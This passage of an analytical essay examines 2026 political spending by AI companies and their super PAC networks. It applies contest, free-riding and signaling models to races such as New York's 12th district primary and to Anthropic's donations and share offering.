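
V × x/(x + y) − x.

A should keep spending as long as another dollar raises the first term by more than a dollar. That term grows at the rate V × y/(x + y)², so A stops when that rate equals 1. B faces the same choice, so they spend the same amount. Setting y = x gives V/(4x) = 1, or x = V/4.

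If the prize is worth V = 100, each side spends 25, wins half the time and nets 25 on average. If neither had spent anything and the odds had still been even, each would have netted 50 on average. Together, the two sides spend half the value of the prize without changing their odds.

Neither side gains by cutting its spending alone. If A cuts its spending to 10 while B stays at 25, A's chance of winning falls to 29 percent and its net gain to about 19. An agreement to spend nothing would also be hard to keep, since a side that secretly spent 1 would be certain to win and would net 99.

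The waste grows with the number of contenders. When n equal sides compete for a prize worth V, each spends V(n − 1)/n². Four sides competing for a prize of 100 therefore spend 18.75 each, or 75 in total. Ten sides spend 90 in total, and each gains only 1 on average after its spending.

Unequal stakes reduce the waste. If the prize is worth 100 to A and only 50 to B, A spends about 22 and B about 11, and A wins two thirds of the time. Matching a rival's increase in spending also isn't always the best response. When the prize is worth 100 to A, A should spend 16 if its rival spends 4, and 25 if its rival spends 25. But if the rival spends 49, A should cut its spending to 21, and if the rival spends 100, A should spend nothing.

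Taken literally, the model predicts far too much spending. If the prize were the $20 billion law considered earlier, each side would spend $5 billion. The prediction falls if money decides only a small part of the outcome. If it decides 1.5 percent, each side would spend $75 million, about what Leading the Future's super PACs had raised by the end of March. But that percentage was chosen to fit the figure, so the match is not evidence for the model.

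### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, the New York candidate who drew $21.3 million of the two networks' $50.7 million in primary spending, is a 35-year-old Democrat who has sat in the state assembly since 2023. He has a master's degree in computer science and was a data scientist at Palantir, a data analysis company with large government contracts. In the assembly he co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish information about their safeguards and report safety incidents.

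In October 2025 Bores entered the Democratic primary for the central Manhattan seat in Congress that Jerry Nadler was giving up. The primary would probably decide who replaced Nadler because the district is so heavily Democratic, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Leading the Future made Bores its main target almost immediately. His campaign said the group had pledged $10 million to defeat him and that its founders wanted to "make an example" of him.

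Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, ran the attacks. In an early ad, it argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) reports that Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on its first ad, in December, and $326,000 on a second in January. Think Big used the second ad to accuse Bores of making hundreds of thousands of dollars by "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency. That is a damaging charge in a Manhattan Democratic primary.

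Palantir did have a contract with ICE while Bores worked there. He says he never worked on it and left the company because of it, although City & State points out that the controversy began well before he left. His lawyers sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter, but the group kept running the ad. Joe Lonsdale, a known backer of Leading the Future, co-founded Palantir. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, responded that Lonsdale had given to the network's Republican arm, not to Think Big.

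Public First's Democratic arm entered the race on 19 February with $450,000 for Bores. By then Think Big had spent $1.1 million against him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Three weeks later, each network cited a poll as evidence that its ads were working. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that Public First's poll had Bores leading with 20 percent, one point ahead of another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. Leading the Future's poll had Bores at 11 percent and Lasher at 6. Prediction markets strongly favored Lasher, who went on to win.

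Spending in support of Bores had overtaken spending against him by May, according to the advocacy group Guardrails Alliance's tally of official filings (2026). By mid-June, Newsday put the spending against him at $7.6 million, and the spending for him by groups partly funded by Anthropic at more than $10 million. The counts in the table don't all cover the same groups, so they show the order of events more reliably than the exact amounts.

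| Spending to date, $ million | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| January (City & State) | 0.45 | – |
| 19 February (Bloomberg Government) | 1.1 | 0.45 |
| Early March (Transformer) | 1.95 | 0.60 |
| May (Guardrails Alliance) | 2.86 | 4.16 |
| Mid-June (Newsday) | 7.6 | more than 10 |
| Final, the two networks only | about 8.1 | about 13.2 |

The last row combines two sources. Sledge gives $21.3 million for both networks, and Stan gives a little over $8.1 million for Leading the Future, which leaves about $13.2 million for Public First. Stan's own figure for Public First is about $15 million, but that is hard to reconcile with Tech Influence Watch's *Networks*, which gives a July total of $15.6 million for every Democrat the network supported. At least $1.6 million of that went to Valerie Foushee in North Carolina, leaving at most about $14 million for the others. The totals of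 $27 million and $29 million that also circulate for the race include other groups, such as a super PAC set up by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, which spent $3.3 million on Bores.

Bores's opponents used this help against him. Fortune (2026) reported that at a debate in June, Lasher brought up the money from Anthropic and Larsen, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, called Bores's proposed regulation "a dream come true" for tech companies. More spending always improves a side's odds in the contest model, but a real candidate can lose votes because of who is paying for the ads.

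Lasher won on 23 June with 39 percent of the vote. Bores came second and Schlossberg a distant third. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself and supports a moratorium on building data centres. Neither AI network had spent heavily on him, though the former mayor Michael Bloomberg put in $10 million. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Lasher used his victory speech to tell the two big AI companies he would not be taking his cues from either of them.

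Leading the Future's target, Bores, lost, but the group did not celebrate. Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode AI, took this as a sign that the group knew it wasn't responsible for the result. He told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores said his opponents had tried to make people afraid and had instead learned "how ready people are to push back". Before the vote, Brad Carson of Public First had said that Lasher was also very good on AI and that "we win either way".

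Calvin's account is plausible, and WYSU also concluded that the ads mainly raised Bores's profile. But the attacks began within weeks of Bores entering the race, when most candidates without a famous name would poll in single digits, and he later benefited from more than $13 million of friendly advertising, so the result doesn't show how much of his rise came from the backlash. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post by supporters, goes further and says Leading the Future's ads left out his support for AI safety because the group's own position was so unpopular. That explanation fits the ICE ad but not the ad about state rules.

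If each network spent the optimal amount under the contest model, the race was worth about $34 million to Leading the Future and $56 million to Public First. Those values seem too high for one new member of the House, especially since the most likely alternative to Bores had backed the same law. They make more sense if the networks were competing to influence what other politicians would conclude from the race.

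### What the win rates show

Both networks have mostly backed winners. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only with Bores. White's *Election results* counts AI and cryptocurrency groups together and finds that they achieved their goal in 80 of the 88 seats where they spent money on primaries.

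But a group can get a record like this by picking favourites. If it supports only candidates who have a 95 percent chance of winning without its help, it should expect about 25 wins in 26 decided races, which is what Leading the Future got. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the AI groups mostly support incumbents. They also back newcomers, but often ones with strong help from elsewhere. Fox News reported, for example, that President Trump had already endorsed two of the Republicans in one of Leading the Future's rounds of spending.

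Spending on safe seats can still make sense. In March Leading the Future spent at least $500,000 on each of three Republican primaries in Texas and North Carolina, and its candidates won all three. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) noted that the winners were all but guaranteed to reach Congress. A new member may be grateful for $500,000 whether or not it changed the result. The spending would then be a way of buying access, and would be little evidence of whether the ads move voters.

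The groups' record looks much worse when measured by dollars instead of races. Public First won ten of 11 races, but Bores accounted for about 63 percent of the $20.8 million it had spent by July. In White's data, 28 percent of the primary money went to the losing side, although the groups clearly missed their goal in fewer than 5 percent of seats. They tended to lose in close, expensive races. In Illinois, Fortune (2026) reported, AI and cryptocurrency companies "spent big and lost often", and AI groups spent $1.43 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost.

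That doesn't prove the money was useless. Groups spend most where they expect a close result, so expensive races should produce more losses even if every dollar helps. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar candidates in similar districts with and without the money, and a single year has too few such races. Axios judged in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone, which seems right. The contest view doesn't depend much on whether the money worked. In the model, the two sides' spending cancels out, and a side that concludes its money achieved nothing still can't safely stop.

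Most of the primary money doesn't look like a contest between the networks. Kovacevich described New York as the only race so far in which both had fought over the same seat, so the remaining $29.4 million, or 58 percent of the total, went to candidates the other network wasn't trying to beat. The groups may have been competing across Congress as a whole, each trying to build up friendly members before its rival did, but a group with no rival would also want friendly members.

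### Common aims and free-riding

AI companies also want many of the same things, and each has the incentive described earlier to let the others pay for them. This free-riding leads to too little spending. Mancur Olson, who made the argument famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), expected small groups to suffer from it less than large ones, especially if one member has enough at stake to pay alone.

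The same problem can reduce spending in a lobbying contest. Suppose each side in the earlier example is made up of five companies, each of which would get 20 of the 100 if its side won. Each company weighs another dollar of spending against its own 20 rather than the full 100, so each side spends 5 in total, where a single company would have spent 25. If one company on each side stands to get 60 and the others 10 each, the company with 60 pays for all of its side's spending, which comes to 15.

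Leading the Future's finances look rather like the second case, since much of the money comes from Andreessen Horowitz, its founders and Greg Brockman. OpenAI is not a known donor, though it would benefit from most of what the group wants. It may be free-riding, or it may not want to be publicly tied to a group that some of its staff have given money to oppose.

The two networks also disagree less than their advertising suggests. CNBC found that both want some safeguards and want to protect children online. Carson accepts that a comprehensive federal law could override state laws. Leading the Future supports the version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed after weakening its reporting requirements and penalties. It opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger version. On issues where the networks agree, a developer gains little by outspending a rival and could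 leave the work to others.

Developers also share an interest in getting sites and electricity for data centres, and some pursue it through trade associations. In the first quarter of 2026, the Data Center Coalition spent less than half as much on lobbying as OpenAI did. Olson would have expected such a gap, but the comparison is loose because the coalition's members also lobby for data centres on their own. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. Underspending by the industry might have contributed, but the public's dislike of data centres is probably enough to explain the results.

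Rivalry and free-riding can therefore both affect the same company's spending. A developer may spend too much on the questions that divide it from its competitors, such as how strict a national law should be, and too little on those where they agree. Total spending can't show which effect is larger.

### Reacting to a rival, or to the same bill

The best evidence for the rivalry view comes from the donors. Public First began, in Newsday's words, "explicitly to counter Leading the Future". Larsen said his decision to spend on Bores "resulted directly from OpenAI’s threats to make examples of candidates". When Anthropic gave its first $20 million, it complained that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations" that oppose stronger rules. Political donors have reason to present their spending as defensive, so these statements need some discounting. But Public First was formed after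 Leading the Future and is organised much like it, with one arm for each party.

Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future was itself a response to Anthropic, which cautiously supported a California AI safety bill in 2024 and then endorsed other state laws. If he is right, the contest began with support for legislation, and the spending came later. Carson denies that Public First is Anthropic's instrument. He told Newsday that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything. Those donors had no competing product to protect, so commercial rivalry with OpenAI can't explain their gifts, although alarm at Leading the Future's money might.

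Both networks were also watching the same bills, so the order of events can't show whether one spent because the other did. In late 2025, when Public First was getting started, Republicans in Congress were trying again to override state AI laws. Public First would have had good reason to raise money that autumn even if it had never heard of Leading the Future.

The Bores race should be a better test, since the candidate and his law stayed the same while the spending changed. It doesn't show the two sides responding quickly to each other. By Axios' count in April, Public First's Democratic arm had spent nearly $470,000 on Bores, hardly more than the $450,000 it announced in February, even though spending on the attacks had grown by at least $850,000 in the meantime. Both sides then spent far more in the last weeks before the vote. They may have been responding to each other, but campaigns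 normally spend most of their money just before an election.

The amount of spending suggests escalation more than its timing does. The networks spent far more in New York, where they faced each other, than the $1.43 million AI groups spent on Jackson's race or the $1.14 million they spent on another Illinois primary. Escalation could explain the difference, but so could the RAISE Act, which made Bores unusually important to both networks before either had spent anything.

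## The view that spending is a signal to officials, voters, staff and investors

Political spending can help a donor even if it changes no law and wins no election, provided the people the donor wants to influence notice it. Officials and job applicants may conclude that Anthropic takes safety seriously when it gives money to a group that wants stricter rules. After Leading the Future spends millions against one candidate, others may conclude that they should not try to regulate AI. In both cases the donor is paying to change what an audience believes, and the audience has to decide whether the spending is good evidence for that belief.

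### When a donation is good evidence

The economist Michael Spence worked out the standard theory of signaling in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). He argued that employers might pay more for a degree even if students learned nothing useful from it, because able students find a degree easier to get. If the higher wage isn't worth the effort for weaker students, employers can treat the degree as evidence of ability. A costly signal is an act that shows what kind of actor someone is because a different kind wouldn't find it worth imitating. If both kinds of student found the degree equally hard, employers would learn nothing from it, however hard it was.

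Suppose officials can't tell whether a developer sincerely wants strict rules or is an opportunist that wants to look responsible. Either kind of developer gains 30 if officials believe it is sincere, and a donation to a group campaigning for a strict law costs 20. The law itself would cost the opportunist 200 but the sincere developer nothing, perhaps because the sincere developer already does what the law requires.

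| Effect of the donation on the law's chances | Sincere developer's net gain | Opportunist's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Up 10 points | 30 − 20 − 0 = +10 | 30 − 20 − 20 = −10 |
| Up 1 point | 30 − 20 − 0 = +10 | 30 − 20 − 2 = +8 |

The opportunist breaks even if the donation raises the law's chances by 5 points. If it raises them by 10 points, only the sincere developer donates, so officials are right to take the donation as a sign of sincerity. If it raises them by 1 point, both developers donate, and officials can't tell them apart.

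A weak law spoils the signal in the same way. If the law would cost the opportunist only 20, a donation that raised its chances by 10 points would again leave the opportunist with a gain of 8. A bigger donation can help a little. If the donation were 29 and raised the law's chances by 1 point, the opportunist would lose 1 and the sincere developer would gain 1. But if the donation had no effect on the law, no amount would separate the two, because both would face the same cost and benefit. A donation is therefore informative only if it moves policy towards rules that would hurt an opportunist.

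Anthropic's $40 million may not meet this demanding standard. An imitator of similar size could easily afford the same gifts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's money on hand at $131 billion, so the two gifts came to about 0.03 percent of it. Suppose being believed is worth $1 billion to a company like this, and a strict law would cost an opportunist $100 billion, roughly a tenth of its value. The gifts would then have to raise the law's chances by about one percentage point to deter the opportunist. Both dollar figures are guesses, and nobody can measure an effect that small, so an official can't tell from the gifts alone which kind of developer made them.

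### Gifts that the public can see

Secret spending can't signal anything to the public. Public First Action, as a 501(c)(4) group, did not have to name Anthropic as a donor, but Anthropic announced its first gift on its own website. This is some of the best evidence that Anthropic meant the gift as a signal. But it may simply have wanted to avoid embarrassment, since the gift might have leaked and Anthropic asks for transparency rules itself.

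The donors who gave Public First Action most of its other money chose to stay anonymous, so they weren't trying to impress voters or customers. They could still have been signalling to the group's leaders, or to officials who heard about the gifts privately. Greg Brockman's donations to Leading the Future are harder to interpret. A super PAC must name its donors, so his name would have become public whether or not he wanted it to, but he could have given instead to the network's nonprofit, which doesn't have to name them.

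According to Bot Mutiny, Leading the Future's Republican arm reported spending $17.4 million through a Delaware company called Summit Ridge Media Group, and its Democratic arm reported spending $21.3 million through another, Lantern Production Consultants. A lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center suggested that the consultants and producers behind those payments might not want their names in FEC reports. If she is right, they think working for Leading the Future is bad for their reputations.

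### Officials, staff, customers and voters

Officials have the most to offer a developer they trust, such as a say in how a bill is written. But they disagree about which signals show that a developer can be trusted. David Sacks took Anthropic's advocacy as evidence of attempted regulatory capture, and President Trump has called Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company" (Lansing 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*).

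Anthropic described the possible consequences in its S-1, the registration statement a company files before first selling shares to the American public. The company might face investigations or selective enforcement, and the government might treat it worse when awarding contracts or deciding on visas for its staff. Anthropic still expects to keep backing political groups and speaking out on AI policy (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

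Retaliation of this kind could make the signal more convincing, because an opportunist would rather stay on good terms with the government in power. The second gift, in late July, would then be better evidence than the first, because by that time the President had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on it. Neither dispute was about donations, but both showed how much an unfriendly administration could hurt the company. A cynic could reply that Anthropic had little goodwill left to lose with this administration, and that the gift was a cheap way to make friends in the next Congress.

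Staff are a more promising audience, because some of the researchers whom frontier developers compete to hire care a great deal about safety, and a reputation for taking it seriously helps attract them. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon, who later became a whistleblower, joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors pressed ahead.

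Staff can also check a company's claims from the inside. An opportunist that attracted safety-minded researchers with a well-publicised donation would employ many people likely to notice the deception, and some of them would resign or talk to reporters. That makes pretending riskier for the opportunist, even if the donation has no effect on any law. Staff need the signal less once they have started work, since they see how the company makes decisions, so a donation should matter most to people choosing between job offers.

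The link between political gifts and sales to customers is much weaker. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst calls safety central to Anthropic's brand and lists damage to business customers' trust among the consequences of a failure. But a company choosing an AI model mostly wants to know whether the model will leak its data or delete its files, and it can learn more about this from test results and contract terms than from a donation.

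Political fights can also drive customers away. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contract protections. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic's refusal put contracts at risk, so it was probably a more expensive signal than either donation.

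Lansing thinks Anthropic's openness about danger is also good public relations, since it makes the company seem trustworthy to a suspicious public. Supporting particular safety bills gives the company concrete examples to cite. Voters are hard to win over this way, however, because many dislike the spending itself. The Nation (2026) complained in March that each company tries to convince people it is one of the good ones while opposing candidates who promise to take on the AI lobby. Its example was the North Carolina primary in which Public First's Democratic arm helped Valerie Foushee against a progressive challenger, Nida Allam.

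### Investors and the share offering

Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October and priced its shares at $83 each on 18 November (Anthropic 2026). The company itself was selling about 956 million shares, for $79.4 billion before fees. If its gifts to Public First Action raised the share price by as little as five cents, they more than paid for themselves in the offering alone. A 1 percent drop in the price because of the political quarrels around the company would have cost it almost $800 million, about twenty times what it gave.

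A share offering could therefore be a strong motive either to spend or to keep quiet. Investors might welcome lobbying that makes the law more predictable, and a reputation for safety could reassure them that the company will avoid a disaster. They have less reason to welcome a campaign for rules that would limit what the company can sell. Anthropic and OpenAI both lobbied at record levels in the spring, when investors expected each to go public, which is consistent with a push before the offerings. But the bills, the midterm elections and Anthropic's disputes with the government could also explain the timing.

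In passages that Lansing quotes from the filing, Anthropic tells investors that it has advocated, and expects to keep advocating, rules that could increase its compliance burdens "or otherwise slow our growth relative to competitors". The company also warns that regulators have used its safety disclosures as a basis for closer scrutiny, and could ask more of it than of less open competitors.

The State of AI argues that such warnings mean more in a prospectus than in a speech. Talking about existential risk had few downsides for Anthropic and helped set it apart from competitors, whereas the risk factors in an S-1 are statements made under legal liability to people deciding whether to buy shares. That is a fair point about honesty, but the warnings still don't distinguish a sincere company from an opportunistic one. Companies list almost anything that might go wrong, because shareholders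 could sue over a risk they left out. Risks take up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's filing. Lawyers for an opportunistic company that had made the same gifts would have told it to disclose the same political risks.

Mowshowitz reads the filing almost the opposite way. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, the same donation can't easily reassure both safety-minded recruits and investors. The recruits want to hear that Anthropic would give up a lot of money for safety, while the investors want to hear that it won't have to.

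The founders don't need investors' approval to keep donating. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters and is held by a company the seven founders control. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anyone buying the shares could see that the political spending might continue even if they objected.

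If the offering was a major reason for the gifts, they should become smaller now that it is over. A fall in 2027 would be weak evidence of this, because donors always give less in years without a federal election. The 2028 campaign will be a fairer comparison. Anthropic's lobbying reports will be less useful, since companies that have begun to lobby tend to continue.

### The threat

A donor can also spend to show that opposing it is dangerous. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future is modelled, did this in 2024. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the PAC spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California, and helped to unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator sceptical of cryptocurrency.

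Voters didn't need to know why Fairshake wanted these candidates to lose, but other politicians understood who was paying and why. A critic in Common Dreams says groups with an unpopular cause run ads on unrelated subjects, and that the cryptocurrency industry beat Brown this way. Leading the Future's ad about Bores and immigration enforcement also gave voters no reason to think about AI, though every legislator considering an AI bill could see the connection.

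Leading the Future uses Fairshake's method and shares some of its people. Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors, and Josh Vlasto was also Fairshake's spokesman. When Leading the Future launched with about $100 million, it said it would oppose both policies that "stifle innovation" and the people who support them. Announcements like this are part of the threat, because a fund can't deter legislators who have never heard of it.

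A donor can deter legislators by threatening to spend against them, as long as few resist. Suppose a group has $100 million and each attack costs $10 million, so it can attack ten people. Suppose also that an attack lowers a legislator's chance of re-election by 10 points, and that each legislator would accept a loss of up to 5 points to sponsor a strict AI bill. If ten legislators sponsor such bills, each can expect an attack and would regret it. If forty do, each has a one in four chance of being attacked, for an expected loss of 2.5 points, and sponsoring the bill is worthwhile. The threat stops working once there are more than twenty sponsors, but legislators who expect fewer than twenty will not want to sponsor a bill.

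If the threat works completely, the group never has to spend anything, so a large unspent fund could mean either that legislators have complied or that the donors have given up. An attack that costs more than the seat is worth shows that the group is not bluffing, because a bluffer would save the money.

The New York race gave other legislators mixed evidence. Bores lost, but Fortune (2026) reported that the winner, Micah Lasher, then pledged to pursue the same AI agenda. WYSU (2026) pointed out that Lasher had also supported the state's AI law without attracting the same attacks. A cautious legislator might conclude that voting for an AI law is safe but being best known for writing one is risky. That could still weaken regulation, because bills need sponsors willing to fight for them.

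### The retreat from contested races

By the autumn, the AI networks had largely stopped spending on close races. Sledge analysed election records and independent race ratings for The Intercept and found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He attributes this to public anger about data centres and lost jobs, which had grown during the year. Campaign finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

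The 5 percent covers only contested races in the general election, but the total also includes the primaries, where most of the money went to races whose outcome was in doubt. The other 95 percent therefore did not all go to safe candidates. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) puts the two networks' spending at $50.7 million on the primaries and $8.5 million on the general election by late October. Five percent of the combined total is about $3 million, so roughly a third of the general-election money went to contested races. The bigger change from the primaries to the general election was the drop in the networks' total spending.

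In the one large contested race left, Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, according to Stan. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Some polling supports the hostility explanation. In a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had received help from an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns for tougher rules, commissioned the poll, and people often overstate how much a single fact would change their vote. Many voters never learn who paid for an ad unless the other candidate tells them, as Andrews did with the nickname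 for Graham.

Sledge offered another explanation on The Intercept's podcast. The groups may just want "a few friends in Congress", since a few well-placed members can stop a bill even if they could never pass one. Supporting a candidate who is certain to win is a reliable way to make such friends, while a contested race is riskier and more expensive. The networks' $8.5 million was about 0.2 percent of the more than $4 billion spent on advertising in House and Senate races by October. The same sum has much more effect in a primary with few voters and little other advertising.

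Party politics could matter too. The networks can help a friendly member of either party in a primary without threatening the other party's seats. But a close general election may decide who controls Congress, and the losing party would remember who paid to defeat it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Fairshake courted both parties in 2024 and still helped defeat a Democratic senator.

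Some of the money may have gone to state races, which a count of congressional spending leaves out. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes groups on both sides of the regulation debate trying to influence those races. Leading the Future also ended the elections with just over $20 million unspent, which it could use to threaten members of the next Congress. A spokesman for Public First, a rival group, said Leading the Future's biggest backers were "walking away", but Public First has an interest in saying so.

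Public hostility and the search for reliable friends are probably both part of the explanation, because both favour backing candidates who are likely to win easily. A candidate with a 30-point lead can accept help from an unpopular donor at little risk, while one in a close race may lose votes by doing so. Hostility does more damage to the AI groups' ability to threaten candidates than to their search for friends. During the general election, Sledge noticed candidates competing to appear more supportive of AI safety and regulation, which suggests they did not fear the groups' money.

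## The view that the spending expresses sincere beliefs

People on both sides of the political fight over AI say they spend money to support policies they believe in. Their sincerity is hard to test, because a donor who cared only about money would say the same thing.

### What Anthropic says it wants

When Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million for Public First Action on 12 February, it argued that AI was improving much faster than governments were responding. The company had repeatedly redesigned a difficult hiring test for engineers because successive AI models beat it. The United States still had no federal framework for AI, and 69 percent of Americans told pollsters that the government was doing too little to regulate it.

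Anthropic expected the group to work for a federal framework and for rules that make developers more open about how they manage risks. It opposed preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. It also wanted export controls on AI chips and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. The company denied that these policies were for its own benefit, arguing that "effective AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also said that disclosure rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. That counters part of David Sacks's charge, since a company trying to burden smaller competitors would not ask lawmakers to exempt them.

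By 21 July, when Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million, it had decided that "transparency alone is insufficient". It now wanted governments to check developers' safety claims, fine those that broke the rules, and be able to slow or block the release of a model that could cause a catastrophe. Both gifts may be spent only on public education and policy work, not on elections.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei explains why Anthropic's demands grew. In 2023 and 2024 he expected AI to become dangerous but could not tell what form the danger would take, so a detailed law might have forced developers to work on things that turned out not to matter. He says this had already happened with Anthropic's voluntary safety rules, and gives it as the reason for his mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks. Disclosure rules were a way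 to collect evidence until lawmakers knew what to target.

Amodei thinks they now know, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved so good at finding flaws in software. He wants the government to regulate AI models somewhat as it regulates aircraft. Independent experts would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, to escape human control, or to automate AI research in ways that speed up the other dangers. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on testing and on job losses, and called them first steps "to signal our seriousness". Wanting to send a signal is not evidence that he is insincere, because sincere developers have as much reason to send one as insincere developers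 do.

Some policies Anthropic supports would help its business. In July it called for action against distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Stopping this would protect Anthropic's products, and the export controls it supports hold back its Chinese competitors. The company may favour both for national security reasons, as it says, but its support is poor evidence of sincerity because it gives up so little by offering it.

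### The case for speed

Leading the Future's backers think that slowing AI would do more harm than good. In the launch statement that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, the group promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" or that delay AI's benefits. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that without the right policies the United States would "risk ceding the future of AI", along with its economic strength and national security. Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, that slowing AI would cause deaths that the technology could have prevented.

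The argument about lives is serious. Suppose AI will lead to treatments that save a million people a year, and a slowdown delays them by a year. A million people then die who would have been saved. But the world has about eight billion people, so the slowdown would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8,000. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible will reasonably oppose the slowdown, and so will someone who thinks China would carry on regardless and leave the danger as high as before. The second belief is much easier to hold for anyone who takes the risks seriously, which may be why the group talks so much about China.

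Amodei accepts much of this. He wants democracies to stay ahead of China, and he thinks regulators should approve AI-designed medicines faster. But he disagrees about whether testing the most powerful models would make the United States lose its lead.

Greg Brockman told Wired early in 2026 that he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*. He called AI the most impactful technology humanity had ever created, and said that "getting that right and making that benefit everyone" was what mattered most. This explains why he would want to defend AI in public, but not why he thinks strict safety laws would stop it from benefiting everyone.

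Two different $50 million figures circulate for Brockman's donations. One is the total he and his wife, Anna, gave in 2025, which Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* reports as $25 million to Leading the Future and $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. The other is the total they promised Leading the Future, half of which they gave that year. The MAGA Inc. gift was nearly a quarter of what the group raised over six months, according to *OpenAI’s president is a Trump mega-donor*. Trump cannot run for president again, so the gift looks more like support for his administration than an attempt to win an election. A sincere opponent of AI regulation could want to support a president who agreed with him, and so could an executive whose company needed favours.

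### Views older than the money

If a donor held the same view before there was money in it, or lost something by holding it, that would be better evidence of sincerity than the donor's stated reasons. It would also help to know whether people with little to gain give to the same cause, and whether donors argue for the same things in private as in public.

Anthropic's founders do well on the first of these. Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI and started the company in January 2021 because they thought AI development had become careless, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. They had this worry before Anthropic had any revenue. But the company began asking for binding regulation only in 2026, when it was worth close to $1 trillion and could easily afford to comply. Amodei's explanation for waiting is reasonable, but the delay also suited a young company with little money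 to spare.

Brockman also worried about AI early on. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalls running a weekly reading group on AI safety at Stripe, the payments company where he worked until 2015. He wanted to "help AI go slightly better than it would without me". Amodei could have said the same, which suggests that people with similar early concerns can end up funding opposite policies. Brockman's early concern does not show that he opposed regulation before he had a company to protect.

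The test hardly works for Andreessen and Horowitz. They are venture capitalists, who make their money from new technology, so their enthusiasm for it has matched their financial interests throughout their careers.

### What the beliefs have cost

Anthropic suffered real harm from its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. People outside the company shared its objections. Fortune (2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over her own company's Pentagon deal because of similar concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

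Anthropic has also backed away from a commitment when competition made it harder to keep. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, reports that the company gave up what he considers the industry's strongest safety guarantee for new models. Anthropic said it no longer felt that it "made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" when competitors were moving so fast.

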